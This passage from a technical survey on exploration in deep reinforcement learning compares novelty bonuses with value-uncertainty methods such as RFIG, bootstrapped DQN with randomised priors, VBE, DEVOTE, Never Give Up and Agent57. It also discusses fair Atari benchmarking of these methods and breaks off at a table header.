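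which is the squared elliptical bonus. A single prediction may happen to be near zero, but the largest of several rarely is, and this is the anti-concentration in the name. Ash and colleagues proved a regret of about $d\sqrt T$ for one-step linear problems with a limited number of fixed actions, and their deep version was competitive with other bonuses on Atari games. That proof does not extend to the deep version, because the features there keep changing.

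Radji and Maillard (2026), in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning*, keep the features fixed. Their method, RFIG, for random feature information gain, computes $D$ features of the form

$$\sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(\omega_i^\top s+b_i),$$

with each $\omega_i$ drawn at random from a normal distribution and each $b_i$ drawn uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$. The product of two such feature vectors approximates the similarity $\exp(-\lVert s-s'\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$, so states much further apart than the length-scale $\ell$ count as unrelated. The bonus is

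$$\tfrac12\log\bigl(1+\phi^\top L^{-1}\phi\bigr),$$

the information that a noisy measurement at $s$ would give about an unknown smooth function.

The length-scale $\ell$ determines which states count as similar. RFIG first rescales each coordinate to have variance 1, so two independent observations with $d$ unrelated coordinates are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. With $\ell=1$ and 50 coordinates, their similarity is about $10^{-22}$, and almost every observation looks new. Radji and Maillard set $\ell$ to the square root of the effective number of dimensions, which keeps the typical similarity near 0.37 regardless of the number of dimensions. Counting within a fixed radius failed in eight dimensions because it had no such correction.

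RFIG's bonus shrinks faster than the elliptical bonus. After $N$ recorded visits to the same state with $\lambda=1$, the logarithm is close to $1/(N+1)$, so RFIG's bonus is about $1/(2N)$, while the elliptical bonus is about $1/\sqrt N$. Kolter and Ng's slot-machine trap becomes possible when a bonus falls as $1/N$. Radji and Maillard slow the decline by adding only a random 6.25 per cent of the states to $L$. After 1,600 visits, the bonus is then about 0.005 instead of 0.0003, but it still falls as $1/N$.

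Their theorem is also weaker than a regret bound. It bounds the error from using random features instead of the exact similarity, and this error shrinks as $1/n$ with the number of samples $n$. But the proof assumes that $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $n$, which makes the bonus itself shrink at least as fast as $1/n$, so the error relative to the bonus need not shrink. The experiments don't meet this assumption, since they keep $\lambda$ at 1.

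Radji and Maillard added RFIG, with 1,024 features, to PPO and tested it on two classic control tasks, point mazes, miniature Atari games and simulated robots rewarded only for each further unit of distance they covered. Each agent trained for a million steps, with 32 random seeds per setting. Across the tasks, RFIG did better than PPO alone and was competitive with RND. It performed best on the sparse half-cheetah robot and on *Breakout*, while VIME was strong on the ant and walker robots.

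Radji and Maillard gave all the bonuses the same weight and ran the rival methods with common published settings, without tuning them, which they concede may have held back VIME and hash-based counting. They did not test large images, where distance between raw observations poorly reflects similarity and random features of the pixels would have the same problem.

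## Is the novelty of an observation the same as uncertainty about value?

An agent can see something new and still know exactly what to do. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) describes an agent that keeps walking round a room because each new angle earns a bonus, even if it already knows the value of everything in the room. An observation can also look familiar when the agent is uncertain about its value. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, holding the key changes only a few pixels but makes the locked door worth trying.

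### A counterexample with two weights

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) argued in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the mismatch does not depend on images or badly chosen features. Their example is a linear bandit, a problem with one-step episodes in which the agent picks a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers and receives $x^\top\theta$ plus random noise, where the weights $\theta$ are unknown.

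In an invented case with $d=2$, the noise has variance 1, the agent's initial belief about each weight has variance 1, and the agent has tried $x=(1,0)$ a hundred times. The table compares each input's distance from the past data with the agent's uncertainty about that input's expected reward.

| Input | Distance from past data | Standard deviation of expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.10 |
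| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | 0.10 |

A density model that treats nearby points as alike gives its largest bonus to (−1, 0), where the expected reward is the negative of one the agent has measured a hundred times. The next largest bonus goes to (0, 0), where the expected reward is zero whatever the weights are. The model gives a smaller bonus to (1, 0.5), the only input in the table from which the agent would learn anything about the second weight.

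An agent that explores by density has to place a measurement within some radius $\epsilon$ of every possible input, which takes about $1/\epsilon^d$ measurements in $d$ dimensions. With ten dimensions and a radius of 0.1, that is ten billion measurements. An agent that uses the linear structure needs a number of measurements roughly proportional to $d$. Osband and colleagues conclude that counts can lead to arbitrarily poor decisions even when the density estimate is perfect.

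Martin and colleagues proposed measuring novelty in the features that the agent uses to estimate value. This does not answer the objection, because the inputs of a linear bandit are already those features. The elliptical bonus, shown in the right-hand column of the table, does answer it. The problem therefore comes from counting by density or distance, and a generalised count derived from the value model itself avoids it.

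However, the linear agent is efficient only because it makes the strong assumption that the reward is linear. If the reward were zero except near one unknown direction, as in the 26-degree problem of the previous section, a measurement at (1, 0) would give almost no information about the reward at (−1, 0), and the agent would have to search the whole space.

### Where novelty is still a good guide

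In a table, where no state carries information about any other, novelty and uncertainty about value are nearly the same. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2017) shows that, under standard assumptions about the agent's prior beliefs, its uncertainty about one step is at most a constant divided by the visit count. Sasikumar adds that visiting a rarely seen region removes much more uncertainty than revisiting a familiar one, even if the rarely seen region turns out to give little reward.

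Novelty is also useful until the agent finds its first reward, because the agent has little else to direct its exploration. Osband and colleagues concede in an appendix that counts have done well on sparse-reward tasks such as *Montezuma's Revenge* because visiting new states there acts as a stepping stone to the true reward.

A third case is an agent that does not know which task it will face. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* describes the aim of exploration as reducing uncertainty about the environment's rewards and transitions, and knowing the transitions is useful whatever the later reward. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to explore once rewards start to arrive. The agent can then rule out some regions as worthless without visiting all of them, but a novelty bonus still rewards it for visiting them.

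### Adding up uncertainty along a path

An agent can measure its uncertainty about the value function instead of the novelty of an observation. It keeps a posterior, which is a distribution over the value functions consistent with its data, and explores where that distribution is wide. Since value includes future rewards, the agent must combine its uncertainty about many steps into one number.

O'Donoghue and colleagues do this with a recursion like the Bellman equation. Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the local uncertainty, which is the variance of the agent's belief about the average reward for $(s,a)$ plus a term for its doubt about where the action leads. The uncertainty Bellman equation is

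$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a'|s')\,\hat P(s'|s,a)\,u(s',a'),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\hat P$ the agent's average belief about the transitions. They proved that $u(s,a)$ is at least the variance of the posterior over $Q(s,a)$ for any policy, provided that the average rewards are bounded and that no state recurs within an episode. The second condition is mild, since treating the same state at different steps as different states satisfies it.

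Suppose an episode has two steps with known transitions, and the agent's belief about the reward has variance 0.01 at the first step and 0.09 at the second. Computed backwards, $u$ is 0.09 at the second step and $0.01+0.09=0.10$ at the first, which gives a standard deviation of 0.32. An agent with an exploration bonus at each step adds the standard deviations instead, gets $0.1+0.3=0.4$, and so overstates its uncertainty.

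The equation can also overstate the variance. Suppose the first action leads with equal probability to the second state above or to a more familiar state with variance 0.01. The equation gives $0.01+0.5\times0.09+0.5\times0.01=0.06$, but the true variance is 0.035 because the two errors partly cancel in the average.

The difference between adding variances and adding standard deviations grows with the length of the path. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare an action that gives one reward of variance $\sigma^2$ with an action that starts a chain of $H$ steps, each with a reward of variance $\sigma^2/H$. After $n$ tries of each, the agent is equally uncertain about both, with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. But the bonuses along the chain add up to $\sigma\sqrt{H/n}$, which is too large by a factor of $\sqrt H$. The agent has to try the chain $H$ times as often before the two bonuses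 match. In a simulation with $H=10$, where the single reward was the better choice, an agent using the uncertainty Bellman equation settled on that reward much sooner than an agent using bonuses.

This objection applies to exact counts as well as pseudo-counts, because MBIE-EB also sums a $\beta/\sqrt N$ bonus over steps. But adding variances is correct only if the errors at different steps are uncorrelated. In a network that generalises, one badly estimated weight can affect both steps. If the two errors in the example were perfectly correlated, the true standard deviation would be 0.4, and the summed bonuses would match it.

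For deep networks, O'Donoghue and colleagues use the squared elliptical bonus, computed from the last hidden layer of a DQN, as the local uncertainty. A second output of the network learns $u$, with a discount of $\gamma^2$ instead of $\gamma$ because multiplying a quantity by $\gamma$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^2$. At each step the agent adds random noise to every action's value, with standard deviation proportional to $\sqrt u$, and takes the action with the highest result. The theorem does not cover this version, which they describe as "firmly in the territory of heuristic".

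The experiments ran on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames, with three seeds. One comparison agent received an ordinary reward bonus equal to the square root of the same local uncertainty. Scores are percentages of an expert human's score.

| Agent | Median score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with $\epsilon$-greedy | 79 | 21 |
| DQN with reward bonus | 77 | 24 |
| Uncertainty equation, one-step updates | 95 | 26 |
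| Uncertainty equation, 150-step updates | 126 | 35 |

The fairest test of the idea compares the one-step agent with the bonus, because the 150-step agent has the added advantage that its uncertainty reaches earlier states sooner. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the one-step agent learned to score about 500 points, and the 150-step agent reached about 3,000 after 500 million frames. Wayfarer has since reached a higher median score in fewer frames.

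### Following one guess for a whole episode

Thompson sampling explores without computing a variance. The agent draws one value function at random from those it considers plausible and acts as if it were true. It therefore tries each action with roughly the probability it assigns to that action being the best.

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) adapted this to neural networks. The agent is a DQN whose upper layers split into ten separate value functions, or heads. It picks a head at random at the start of each episode and follows it until the episode ends. Each head learns from its own predictions of future value, so a head that overestimates one state passes the overestimate back to the states that lead there.

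That is how the agent achieves deep exploration. Suppose it has reached the tenth state of a long chain but has never gone right from there. It needs only one head that happens to value "right" above "left" in that state, because the head's updates carry this preference back to the start, and in some later episode the agent picks that head and walks all the way. In tests on chains of increasing length, bootstrapped DQN was the only agent whose learning time grew at a manageable rate. An agent that followed the heads' majority vote failed, and so did one that picked a new head at every step. The deep version of the uncertainty Bellman equation also draws fresh noise at every step, so it may share that weakness.

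On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30 per cent faster than DQN on average, though the two methods' best scores were roughly similar. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it found the first key after 20 million frames but did not properly learn from the experience.

The name comes from the bootstrap, a statistical method that estimates uncertainty by refitting a model to random resamples of the data. In the Atari experiments, however, every head trained on all the data, because giving the heads different samples made little difference. The heads differed only in their random starting weights and the separate targets that resulted from them. Osband and colleagues found this surprising and warned that random starting weights would not be enough in every situation.

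### Agreement without evidence

Suppose an agent has received a reward of zero at every step so far. Every resample of its data then contains only zero rewards, so every member of an ensemble trained on these resamples learns to output zero. A neural network that has fitted zeros at all its training points tends to output something near zero elsewhere too. The members' predictions therefore agree even in places where none of them has any data, and the agent has no reason to go there.

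In 2018, Osband and colleagues trained ensembles on eleven points on a line between −1 and 1. The target was 0 at the first ten points and 5 at the last. An ordinary ensemble fitted the points exactly and showed almost no disagreement anywhere. Resampling the data for each member produced disagreement to the right, because some members had not seen the last point, but almost none to the left, where every target was 0.

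Their remedy is the randomised prior function. Each member $k$ has a trainable network $f_k$ and a second network $p_k$ whose random weights never change. The member predicts the sum $f_k+p_k$, and training adjusts $f_k$ until the sum fits the data. In an invented example with four members, the agent has often visited state A, where the reward is always zero, and has never visited state B.

| Member | $p_k$ at A | $f_k$ at A after training | Sum at A | Sum at B |
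|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | −1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | −0.2 |

The trainable part $f_k$ has learned to cancel the prior at A. It has not been trained to do so at B, where the example assumes it is still near zero, so the members disagree there. When the agent picks member 3 for an episode, it heads for B because member 3's value estimate there is 1.3.

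For linear models with normally distributed noise, adding noise to the training targets and penalising large weights in $f_k$ makes each member an exact draw from the Bayesian posterior. This result does not carry over to neural networks, where the method is justified only by analogy. Penalising each member for moving away from its random starting weights is simpler and is equivalent in the linear case, but it worked much less well in deep networks. Osband and colleagues suggest that a network's millions of weights are a poor way to express a belief about its few outputs.

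In tests on DeepSea grids of up to 60 by 60 cells, with 20 ensemble members and five seeds, only the ensemble with priors learned the larger grids, and its learning time grew roughly as the cube of the grid size. In a second task, a cart had to swing up a pole and received a reward only while the pole stood balanced, with a small penalty for moving. Only the ensemble with priors ever obtained a positive reward. Small priors let the agent settle for doing nothing, while large ones take longer to cancel.

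They also gave a DQN agent a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$ based on the true visit counts in DeepSea. It did much worse than the ensemble at every setting of $\beta$. Because the counts were exact, errors in a density model can't explain the result. Osband and colleagues suspect the cause is that adding up standard deviations over many steps is inefficient.

### Spreads that measure something else

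Dropout is another source of variation in a network's output, and it takes less computation than an ensemble. It switches off random units, so the output varies from one pass to the next. But Osband and colleagues proved that, at a fixed dropout rate, the spread is the same whether the agent has seen its data once or a thousand times.

In distributional reinforcement learning, the spread of the learned distribution reflects chance in the returns. Suppose an agent knows that one action pays 1 or 0 with equal probability and another always pays 0.9. If it samples a return for each action and takes the action with the higher sample, it will choose the first action half the time indefinitely, losing 0.4 in expected reward each time.

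Learned variances can also be lost between steps. Suppose a state leads without reward to another whose value the agent is unsure of. The usual squared-error training gives the first state the right average but a variance of zero, since it treats the two values as independent. The ensemble members avoid this because each learns from its own estimate of the next state.

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, proposed a test for whether a network represents the right kind of uncertainty. For example, a classifier might give a drawing a 50 per cent chance of being labelled "rabbit" and a 50 per cent chance of being labelled "duck". Either the drawing is ambiguous and people disagree about it, or it is clear and the network has not learned which it is. A prediction about one person's label cannot distinguish these cases, but a joint prediction about two people's labels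 can. The chance that both say "rabbit" should be a quarter if the drawing is ambiguous, but a half if it is clear, because both people would then give the same label.

An epistemic neural network can express this difference. It takes a random number or vector $z$, the epistemic index, as an extra input. If its output changes with $z$, more data could resolve the uncertainty. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) builds reinforcement learning agents on such networks. An ensemble is the special case in which $z$ is the number of the member. An epinet needs less computation. It is a small network with its own fixed random prior that takes $z$ and the features of a large network as input, and adds its output to the large network's. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks,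 with fewer parameters than two of those networks.

### Errors on invented value functions

RND's error at a state measures how novel that state is, but not how uncertain the agent is about what follows it. Two recent methods change the prediction task so that the error reflects uncertainty about later states. They treat the fixed random network as the value function for an invented reward and train the predictor to match it by temporal-difference learning, as it would learn real values. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) uses this predictor's squared error to measure uncertainty about the long-term return of a given policy.

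Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, built an exploring agent on the same idea in February 2026. For a random function $f$ of states and actions, they define the reward for a step from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$ as

$$f(s,a)-\gamma f(s',a').$$

When the agent adds up these rewards along a path, all the terms cancel except the first, so the value of $(s,a)$ under the invented reward is exactly $f(s,a)$. The agent can therefore compute the correct value in advance and measure its predictor's error.

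Suppose an episode has two steps, $f$ is 3 at the first and 2 at the second, and $\gamma=0.9$. The invented rewards are $3-0.9\times 2=1.2$ and then 2. If the predictor has trained fully on the first step but still outputs 0 for the second, it estimates the first step's value at 1.2. Its error is 1.8, which is the second step's error of 2 discounted once. So a familiar state keeps a bonus as long as the predictor has not learned what follows it. A network trained directly to imitate $f$, as in RND, would output 3 at the first step and have no error.

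The agent, called VBE, has several such functions with a predictor for each. When choosing an action, it adds the largest prediction error to each action's estimated value. The error is usually large for actions the agent has never tried, which gives it a reason to try them. By contrast, an agent receives a reward bonus, like the hash-based bonus of Tang and colleagues, only after the first visit. Wahab and colleagues wanted a method easy to add to existing agents. They say an epinet can match an ensemble with priors using much less computation, but is arguably even harder to implement.

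They compared VBE with several other agents in DeepSea grids without any reward. A grid of size 50 has 1,275 reachable states, and each agent had 10,000 episodes:

- VBE visited every state at every grid size, using a single random function.
- Bootstrapped DQN with priors, with 20 members, covered grids of size 30 and 35 but not the larger ones.
- RND and the anti-concentrated confidence bonuses of Ash and colleagues largely stopped finding new states early on, although RND went on adding a few.
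- A version of VBE that trained its predictors to imitate $f$ directly explored more than RND and less than VBE.

The result for bootstrapped DQN does not contradict the 2018 experiments, which allowed up to 500,000 episodes. The result for RND depends on the choice to have all the agents learn values for the greedy policy, which ignores bonuses. A bonus in a distant corner therefore affected the learned values only if that policy would go there anyway. MBIE-EB, by contrast, plans for the policy that seeks bonuses. In an appendix, Wahab and colleagues trained linear agents on the values of the bonus-seeking policy, and both reward-bonus methods then outperformed VBE. The main comparison therefore shows that VBE suits greedy targets, but it is weaker evidence that reward bonuses cannot explore.

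VBE learned fastest and finished best on all four small classic tasks, with 30 runs each (five for DeepSea). The best number of random functions varied by task from 1 to 20. On six Atari games, with three runs of 25 million steps, VBE beat bootstrapped DQN in every game but did only about as well as the reward bonuses. RND was slightly better on *Pitfall!*, and no agent did well on *Private Eye*. In these experiments the bonuses always shrank to zero, but no theorem guarantees this when the policy changes during training.

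### Three ways a deep value function loses its uncertainty

In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (September 2026), Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues asked why methods of this kind work on some tasks but not others. They started from an epistemic neural network with a fixed random prior, $Q=f+g$, found three faults, and combined a fix for each in an agent called DEVOTE.

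The first fault is that uncertainty can collapse between clusters of data. When trained on three narrow clusters of points on a line, both an ordinary ensemble and one with random networks as priors became confident in the gaps, where their predictions were wrong. A small random network of the usual kind was almost a straight line over the tested range. Training that cancels a straight line at two clusters also cancels it between them, so the ensemble members no longer disagree there. DEVOTE instead uses a sum of many random cosine features, like those in RFIG, as its prior. The length-scale $\ell$ sets how far from the data the uncertainty recovers.

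The new priors were also tested on eight standard datasets, with the middle third of one input's range left out. The score was how often a badly predicted point from the gap received higher uncertainty than a familiar point, where chance gives 0.5. The best cosine priors scored 0.84, random-network priors 0.75 and a plain bootstrapped ensemble 0.73. But the plain ensemble's uncertainty tracked the size of its errors better, with an average correlation of 0.30 against 0.18. The new priors were therefore better than the plain ensemble at flagging unfamiliar inputs but worse at ranking how wrong the predictions were.

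The second fault is that the prior leaks into the reward signal. Because the prior appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, the trainable network in effect learns from the reward

$$r+\gamma g(s',a')-g(s,a).$$

If the true reward is 0, the prior is 1.5 now and −0.8 at the next step, and $\gamma=0.99$, the network is trained on a reward of −2.29. This is the negative of the invented reward in VBE, but here it is mixed with the real reward. The noise then spreads through the value estimates.

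DEVOTE separates the trainable network into three parts, each with its own loss:

1. The base network learns values from the real reward alone.
2. The corrector $c$ learns to output $-g$ at visited state-action pairs, so $g+c$ is near zero there and stays large elsewhere.
3. The residual network learns the discounted sum of the leftovers $|g+c|$ that the agent can expect to meet later.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues checked the separation by freezing a policy and learning its values with each loss. Without the absolute value in the third part, the separated loss gave better uncertainty estimates at every length-scale on a cart-and-pole task, but only at length-scales of 2.5 or more on Cheetah, a simulated running robot.

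The third fault is loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new things after long training on changing targets. An exploring agent's targets change constantly because every visit removes some of the uncertainty it was seeking. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, a growing share of the agent's units became dormant (almost always inactive), and the agent stopped before it had explored the other arm. DEVOTE addresses this with soft resets, which move the weights of the residual network and the exploring policy halfway towards fresh random values at regular intervals and leave the base network unchanged. Stronger resets gave better coverage of the maze. However, dormant units cannot be the whole explanation, because a moderate reset removed nearly all of them and the agent still explored too little.

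### How DEVOTE fared

DEVOTE has one policy that maximises the estimated reward and another that maximises reward plus uncertainty. The second policy chooses all the actions. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested DEVOTE in five environments with five seeds each, choosing the length-scale separately for each environment in a preliminary search.

| Environment | Numbers describing the state | Reward | Steps | Length-scale |
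|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea | 2,500 (one per cell) | none | 500,000 | 1 |
| Spiral maze (PointMaze) | 2 | none | 5 million | 1 |
| Cheetah | 17 | none | 5 million | 7.5 |
| Ant robot in a maze (AntMaze) | 31 | progress and goal | 40 million | 7.5 |
| Robot arm placing a cube | 27 | lifting and goal | 40 million | 1 |

All the agents were built on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions that explores only by keeping its policy random. In the three environments without reward, the measure was the share of the state space each agent visited. DEVOTE covered the most in PointMaze and Cheetah and matched the best other agent in DeepSea. RND improved on plain SAC in DeepSea and Cheetah but failed in PointMaze. Thompson sampling with an ensemble and random-network priors did well only in PointMaze. SOMBRL, which uses the uncertainty of a learned model of the environment,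 improved on SAC in all three but covered less than DEVOTE in PointMaze and Cheetah.

In both tasks with rewards, following the reward alone can leave the agent stuck. In AntMaze, the robot is rewarded for moving towards the goal, but a wall blocks the direct path, so it has to turn away to get round. In the other task, the robot arm is rewarded for lifting a cube, but the reward doesn't indicate where to carry it. DEVOTE had the highest return in both tasks and reached the goals earlier than the other methods. RND was the only other method to solve AntMaze, but it explored less than plain SAC in the robot arm task.

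Removing one repair at a time showed that their importance depends on the environment. Resets mattered most in PointMaze, where the unexplored region keeps moving along the spiral. The cosine priors and the separated loss mattered most in Cheetah. In DeepSea, where each cell has its own input, almost any prior worked.

DEVOTE's length-scale was tuned to each environment while the other methods used shared settings, which weakens the comparison. The length-scale had little effect in DeepSea but a large one in PointMaze and Cheetah, where the best values were at opposite ends of the range. Diaz-Bone and colleagues suggest that a prior has to vary enough to leave uncertainty in new places, but not so much that the corrector cannot cancel the prior in familiar ones.

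The length-scale also brings back the objection from the linear bandit. The leftover $|g+c|$ depends on which state-action pairs the agent has visited and how close others are to them, but not on the rewards. With $\ell=1$ and data only at (1, 0), this kind of prior would keep about 98 per cent of its variance at (−1, 0), where a linear agent can already infer the value. Diaz-Bone and colleagues point out that RND uses the same kind of leftover. As with RND, enough training can remove the leftover after a single visit, even if the reward there is random. DEVOTE is better understood as a careful way to pass novelty back through time than as a posterior over the value of the task.

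DEVOTE has no theoretical guarantee that its uncertainty is accurate or that it explores efficiently. All five tests used short lists of numbers or grid cells rather than images, which would pose the same problem for its cosine prior as for RFIG.

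## Do exploration bonuses improve learning when agents are compared fairly?

New exploration bonuses are usually introduced along with other changes to the agent or its training. The pseudo-count agents of 2016 and 2017 also used the mixed Monte Carlo update, and RND used two value functions and about ten times the usual number of training frames. These agents were compared with published scores from agents that lacked these additions. Measuring what a bonus contributes requires keeping the learning algorithm, the number of frames and the tuning procedure fixed and changing only the bonus.

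Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare, who in 2018 had analysed the harm caused by inaccurate counts, ran such a comparison with two colleagues. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) reported the first results. The full study, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), covers all 60 available Atari games.

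### One learning algorithm for every bonus

Every agent in the study was a version of Rainbow, an improved DQN. All of them learned from three steps at a time, replayed past steps more often if they had predicted them badly, and learned the whole distribution of returns. Each agent trained for 200 million frames, and the emulator repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. Each score is an average over five runs.

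The researchers tested four bonuses: pseudo-counts from CTS, pseudo-counts from PixelCNN, ICM and RND. Two agents had no bonus. One used plain $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, and the other used NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights and learns how much to add. As was customary, the researchers tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* and then used the same settings for every other game. The best scale for the CTS bonus was 0.0005, a hundredth of the value used in 2016.

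The table gives the scores on the seven games with the sparsest rewards.

| Game | $\epsilon$-greedy | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | RND | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 780 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
| *Pitfall!* | −5 | −7 | −11 | −36 | −2 | −16 |
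| *Private Eye* | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 19,422 | 4,340 |
| *Solaris* | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 1,684 | 3,025 |
| *Venture* | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,555 | 1,646 |

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, using a bonus matters a great deal, and much more than the choice of bonus. CTS, the oldest bonus tested, finished within 200 points of RND. It also improved sooner, averaging 232 points after 10 million frames, when RND averaged 1.5. Both had stopped improving by 100 million frames.

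None of the bonuses has a clear advantage over $\epsilon$-greedy in the other six games, and all four are worse on *Gravitar*. Two of these games don't distinguish the methods, because every agent is near the maximum score on *Freeway* and none scores on *Pitfall!*. The averages for *Private Eye* are too unstable to rank the methods. PixelCNN's average fell from 26,765 points after 100 million frames to 12,211 after 200 million.

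These games became known as hard to explore because DQN with $\epsilon$-greedy did badly on them. On *Venture* and *Private Eye*, Rainbow with $\epsilon$-greedy beats both DQN with $\epsilon$-greedy and DQN with a PixelCNN bonus and the mixed Monte Carlo update. The experimental conditions differed, but a better learning algorithm seems to have helped at least as much as the bonus did on these games.

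### The other 53 games

Of the 60 games, the RND agent finished with a higher score than $\epsilon$-greedy in 25, the PixelCNN agent in 24, the ICM agent in 22 and the CTS agent in 18. NoisyNets did so in 44. Many of these differences are small, but they show no general benefit from rewarding novelty. Taïga and colleagues found that methods that did better on *Montezuma's Revenge* tended to do worse across the whole set.

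RND cut the score on *Chopper Command* from 12,578 to 2,675, and ICM cut *Enduro* from 2,153 to 32, but CTS raised *Seaquest* from 16,045 to 27,028. The 2016 experiment with A3C also found large gains and losses, but only one of its two most striking results held up. The CTS bonus again hurt in *Up and Down*, where the score fell from 38,976 to 14,959. In *Zaxxon*, the bonus had greatly raised the score of A3C, which was failing without it, but it lowered Rainbow's score from 15,101 to 10,560.

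The researchers tuned CTS and RND again on five other games, including *Pong* and *Breakout*, because a bonus large enough for *Montezuma's Revenge* may be too large for easy games. Neither bonus did better on easy games outside those five. For RND, the search returned the existing settings, so the agent did not change. For both bonuses, the best scale was the smallest one in the search, which suggests that the five games might have favoured an even smaller bonus.

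Hao and colleagues reached a similar view in a separate comparison of exploration methods. They found that intrinsic rewards help a lot when rewards are sparse or delayed but can worsen performance in ordinary environments, because the agent is no longer optimising the score alone.

### What the comparison left out

This study may understate RND's performance because it tested only the bonus formula, without the two value functions or the bonus returns that continue across episodes. Burda and colleagues' complete agent, trained on ten times as many frames, averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Taïga and colleagues acknowledged that the missing techniques were critical to that result.

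They also expected the same techniques to help the other bonuses. Pseudo-counts had lost a technique too, because the comparison dropped the mixed Monte Carlo update, which DQN agents had needed along with the bonus to do well in the hardest games. The study therefore tests bonus formulas fairly but gives less evidence about complete agents.

Taïga and colleagues extended training to a billion frames on the hard games and five standard test games. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, only RND kept improving. Most other scores on the hard games levelled off, and some fell. The researchers suggest that once a bonus has collapsed, the agent has little incentive to explore, though settings tuned for a billion frames might have worked better.

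They also suggest that bonuses did so little elsewhere because Rainbow already replays rare and surprising steps many times, so the agent can learn from them without a bonus that sends it back to collect more. They did not test this, but later work found strong evidence that the speed of learning from rare events was a bottleneck.

### A bonus that returns with every episode

A bonus based on lifetime experience eventually fades everywhere. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) argues that this is a fundamental limitation, because the agent then has no reason to revisit a familiar place even if something useful lies beyond it. The paper's agent measures novelty in two ways and multiplies the results.

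The episodic part starts from an empty memory at the beginning of each episode. At every step the agent computes features $f(x)$ of its observation, using a network trained like ICM's to predict the agent's own actions. It compares these features with those already in memory and then stores them. The bonus is

$$r^{\text{episodic}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i K\bigl(f(x),f_i\bigr)}+c},\qquad K=\frac{\epsilon}{d^2/d_m^2+\epsilon},$$

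where the sum covers the nearest neighbours in memory, $d$ is the distance to a neighbour, $d_m^2$ is a running average of the squared distance to the furthest of those neighbours, and $c$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.001. An exact repeat contributes 1 to the sum, so the sum works as a visit count for the current episode.

Suppose the agent uses ten neighbours. If it has been in exactly this state four times in the episode, the sum is about 4 and the bonus is about 0.5. If all ten neighbours are at the typical distance, each contributes 0.001, so the sum is 0.01 and the bonus is about 9.9. A state that the agent visited in every earlier episode gets the same bonus as one it has never visited, provided both are equally new in this episode.

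The lifelong part is RND's error, rescaled and limited to a range from 1 to 5, so it can make a new place worth up to five times as much as a familiar one but never reduces the episodic bonus. As a result, the total bonus never vanishes, and an agent that followed it alone would explore forever. To avoid this, one network learns 32 policies with different weights on the bonus, including one with weight zero that is trained only on the game's score.

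Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points on *Pitfall!*. Badia and colleagues describe it as the first agent to score points in the game without demonstrations or hand-designed features.

### Agent57

The new agent still failed in some games that simpler agents played well, and on *Surround* it did no better than random play. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) explains this with the example of a small room that contains one coin. Picking up the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 200 steps. If the bonus averages 0.01 per step, wandering for 200 steps gives a total of 2, so a policy with a bonus avoids the coin while a policy without one goes straight to it. It is hard for a single network to represent both. Agent57 uses separate networks for the value of the score and the value of the bonus, and it played *Surround* almost perfectly.

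Agent57 also chooses among its 32 policies according to their recent scores. The policies differ in how much they explore and in their time horizons, with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999. In *Gravitar*, for instance, the agent first favoured exploratory policies with short horizons, then moved to policies with longer horizons and less exploration.

Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the average human score on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It passed the human score on 51 games within the first five billion frames but needed 78 billion to pass it on all of them. The last game was *Skiing*, where the difficulty is delayed penalties rather than exploration. The agent is penalized for missing a gate only at the end of the run, so it has to work out which earlier mistake caused the penalty.

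The same paper reports a control in which R2D2, the agent on which Never Give Up was built, could choose among discount factors but received no bonus. It beat the human score on 54 games, falling short only on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*.

The table compares this control with Agent57 and its successor MEME, discussed below, after a billion frames. The scores for the control and Agent57 are the highest averages reached during training. The last column shows scores from runs in which the emulator randomly repeated actions.

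| Game | Average human | R2D2, no bonus | Agent57 | MEME | MEME, actions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
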